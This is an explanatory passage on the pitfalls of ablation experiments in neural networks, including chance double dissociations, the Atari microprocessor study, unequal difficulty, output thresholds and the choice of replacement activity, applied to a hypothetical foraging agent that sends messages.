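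Damage to a single place can even produce both kinds of deficit. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) made 100 copies in total from ten trained networks of a simpler kind, and removed random connections between the letter units and the meaning units in each copy. At every level of damage from 10% to 80%, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but some did worse on concrete words.

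They counted any difference in error, however small, so some copies will differ in each direction by luck. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same point about another network with a single route, whose apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. Choosing the message and action sets before seeing the results helps prevent this, because nobody can then pick out the two most extreme cases.

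Small networks make the problem worse. Bullinaria shows that when a network has few hidden units, one of them can contribute so much to an output that removing it shifts the result sharply in either direction. Avoiding this took tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task required. A double dissociation in Bernard and colleagues' original forager would therefore be very weak evidence of a separate communication subsystem.

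### A Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried ablation on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari console and removed one transistor at a time, checking each time whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary for just one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong.

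But no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding numbers, that one game needs when it starts and another does not. Jonas and Kording expect that a transistor's apparent speciality would not carry over to other games. Step 5 is included because a unit that matters only for messages in one arena may perform a general operation that the other tasks in the first test didn't need.

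They also suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. The equivalent for the forager is to compare trials that differ, as far as possible, only in whether a message is needed, as in step 2.

### Unequal difficulty

A double dissociation can come from one shared resource if the two abilities depend on it in different ways. Suppose that damage to a single resource has these invented effects:

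| | Signalling accuracy | Foraging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 60% | 90% |
| Heavy damage | 40% | 20% |

The lightly damaged agent forages better than it signals, and the heavily damaged one signals better than it forages. Yet heavy damage is worse for both abilities, as we would expect if they shared a resource. The index from the worked example correctly gives zero here. If both accuracies started at 100%, the smaller intended loss is 40 points, which is less than the larger side effect of 60.

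A positive score can still mislead. Bullinaria reports that even a strong double dissociation can arise in a network without modules, if training presents one kind of item more often while the other follows more regular rules. For the same reason, a forager trained on a million steering trials and a thousand signalling trials would be a bad subject. The forager should practise both tasks about equally, and random damage should make the two abilities decline at similar rates. Damaging each set of units in stages, from a tenth of the set to all of it, would show whether the losses cross over at only one level of damage.

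### Arbitrary thresholds

Networks produce graded outputs, so researchers have to choose how close to the target an output must be to count as correct. One of Bullinaria's examples uses a limit of 0.1. After a little damage to the network, an output that was barely within the limit fails, while one that was closer to the target still counts as correct.

If a forager's chosen symbol beats the next best by 0.2 and its chosen move beats the next best by 0.5, damage that cuts both leads by 0.3 would change every message but no moves. The table of losses would then show perfect selectivity. Reporting the change in each lead as well as the number of errors would reveal that the damage was equal.

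### Damage from unfamiliar activity

Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it may also put the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training. The agent might then fail even if the unit had nothing to do with the task. Replacing the unit's activity with its average disturbs the network less, though a combination of averages can also be one that never occurred in training.

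Activity copied from another trial is more realistic, but it can give the network wrong information, as with Han and colleagues' language neurons. It also changes very little if the two trials are similar.

The forager's researcher should therefore try all three replacements on both the candidate sets and the random ones. If replacing the message units' activity ruins signalling only when the replacement value is zero, the most likely explanation is that those units don't normally have a value of zero. Briefly retraining the undamaged units on ordinary trials would also help. If an ability returns within a few trials, the replacement probably disrupted only the conditions it normally depends on, but if the agent has to relearn it from the beginning, the replacement probably removed the mechanism that produced it.
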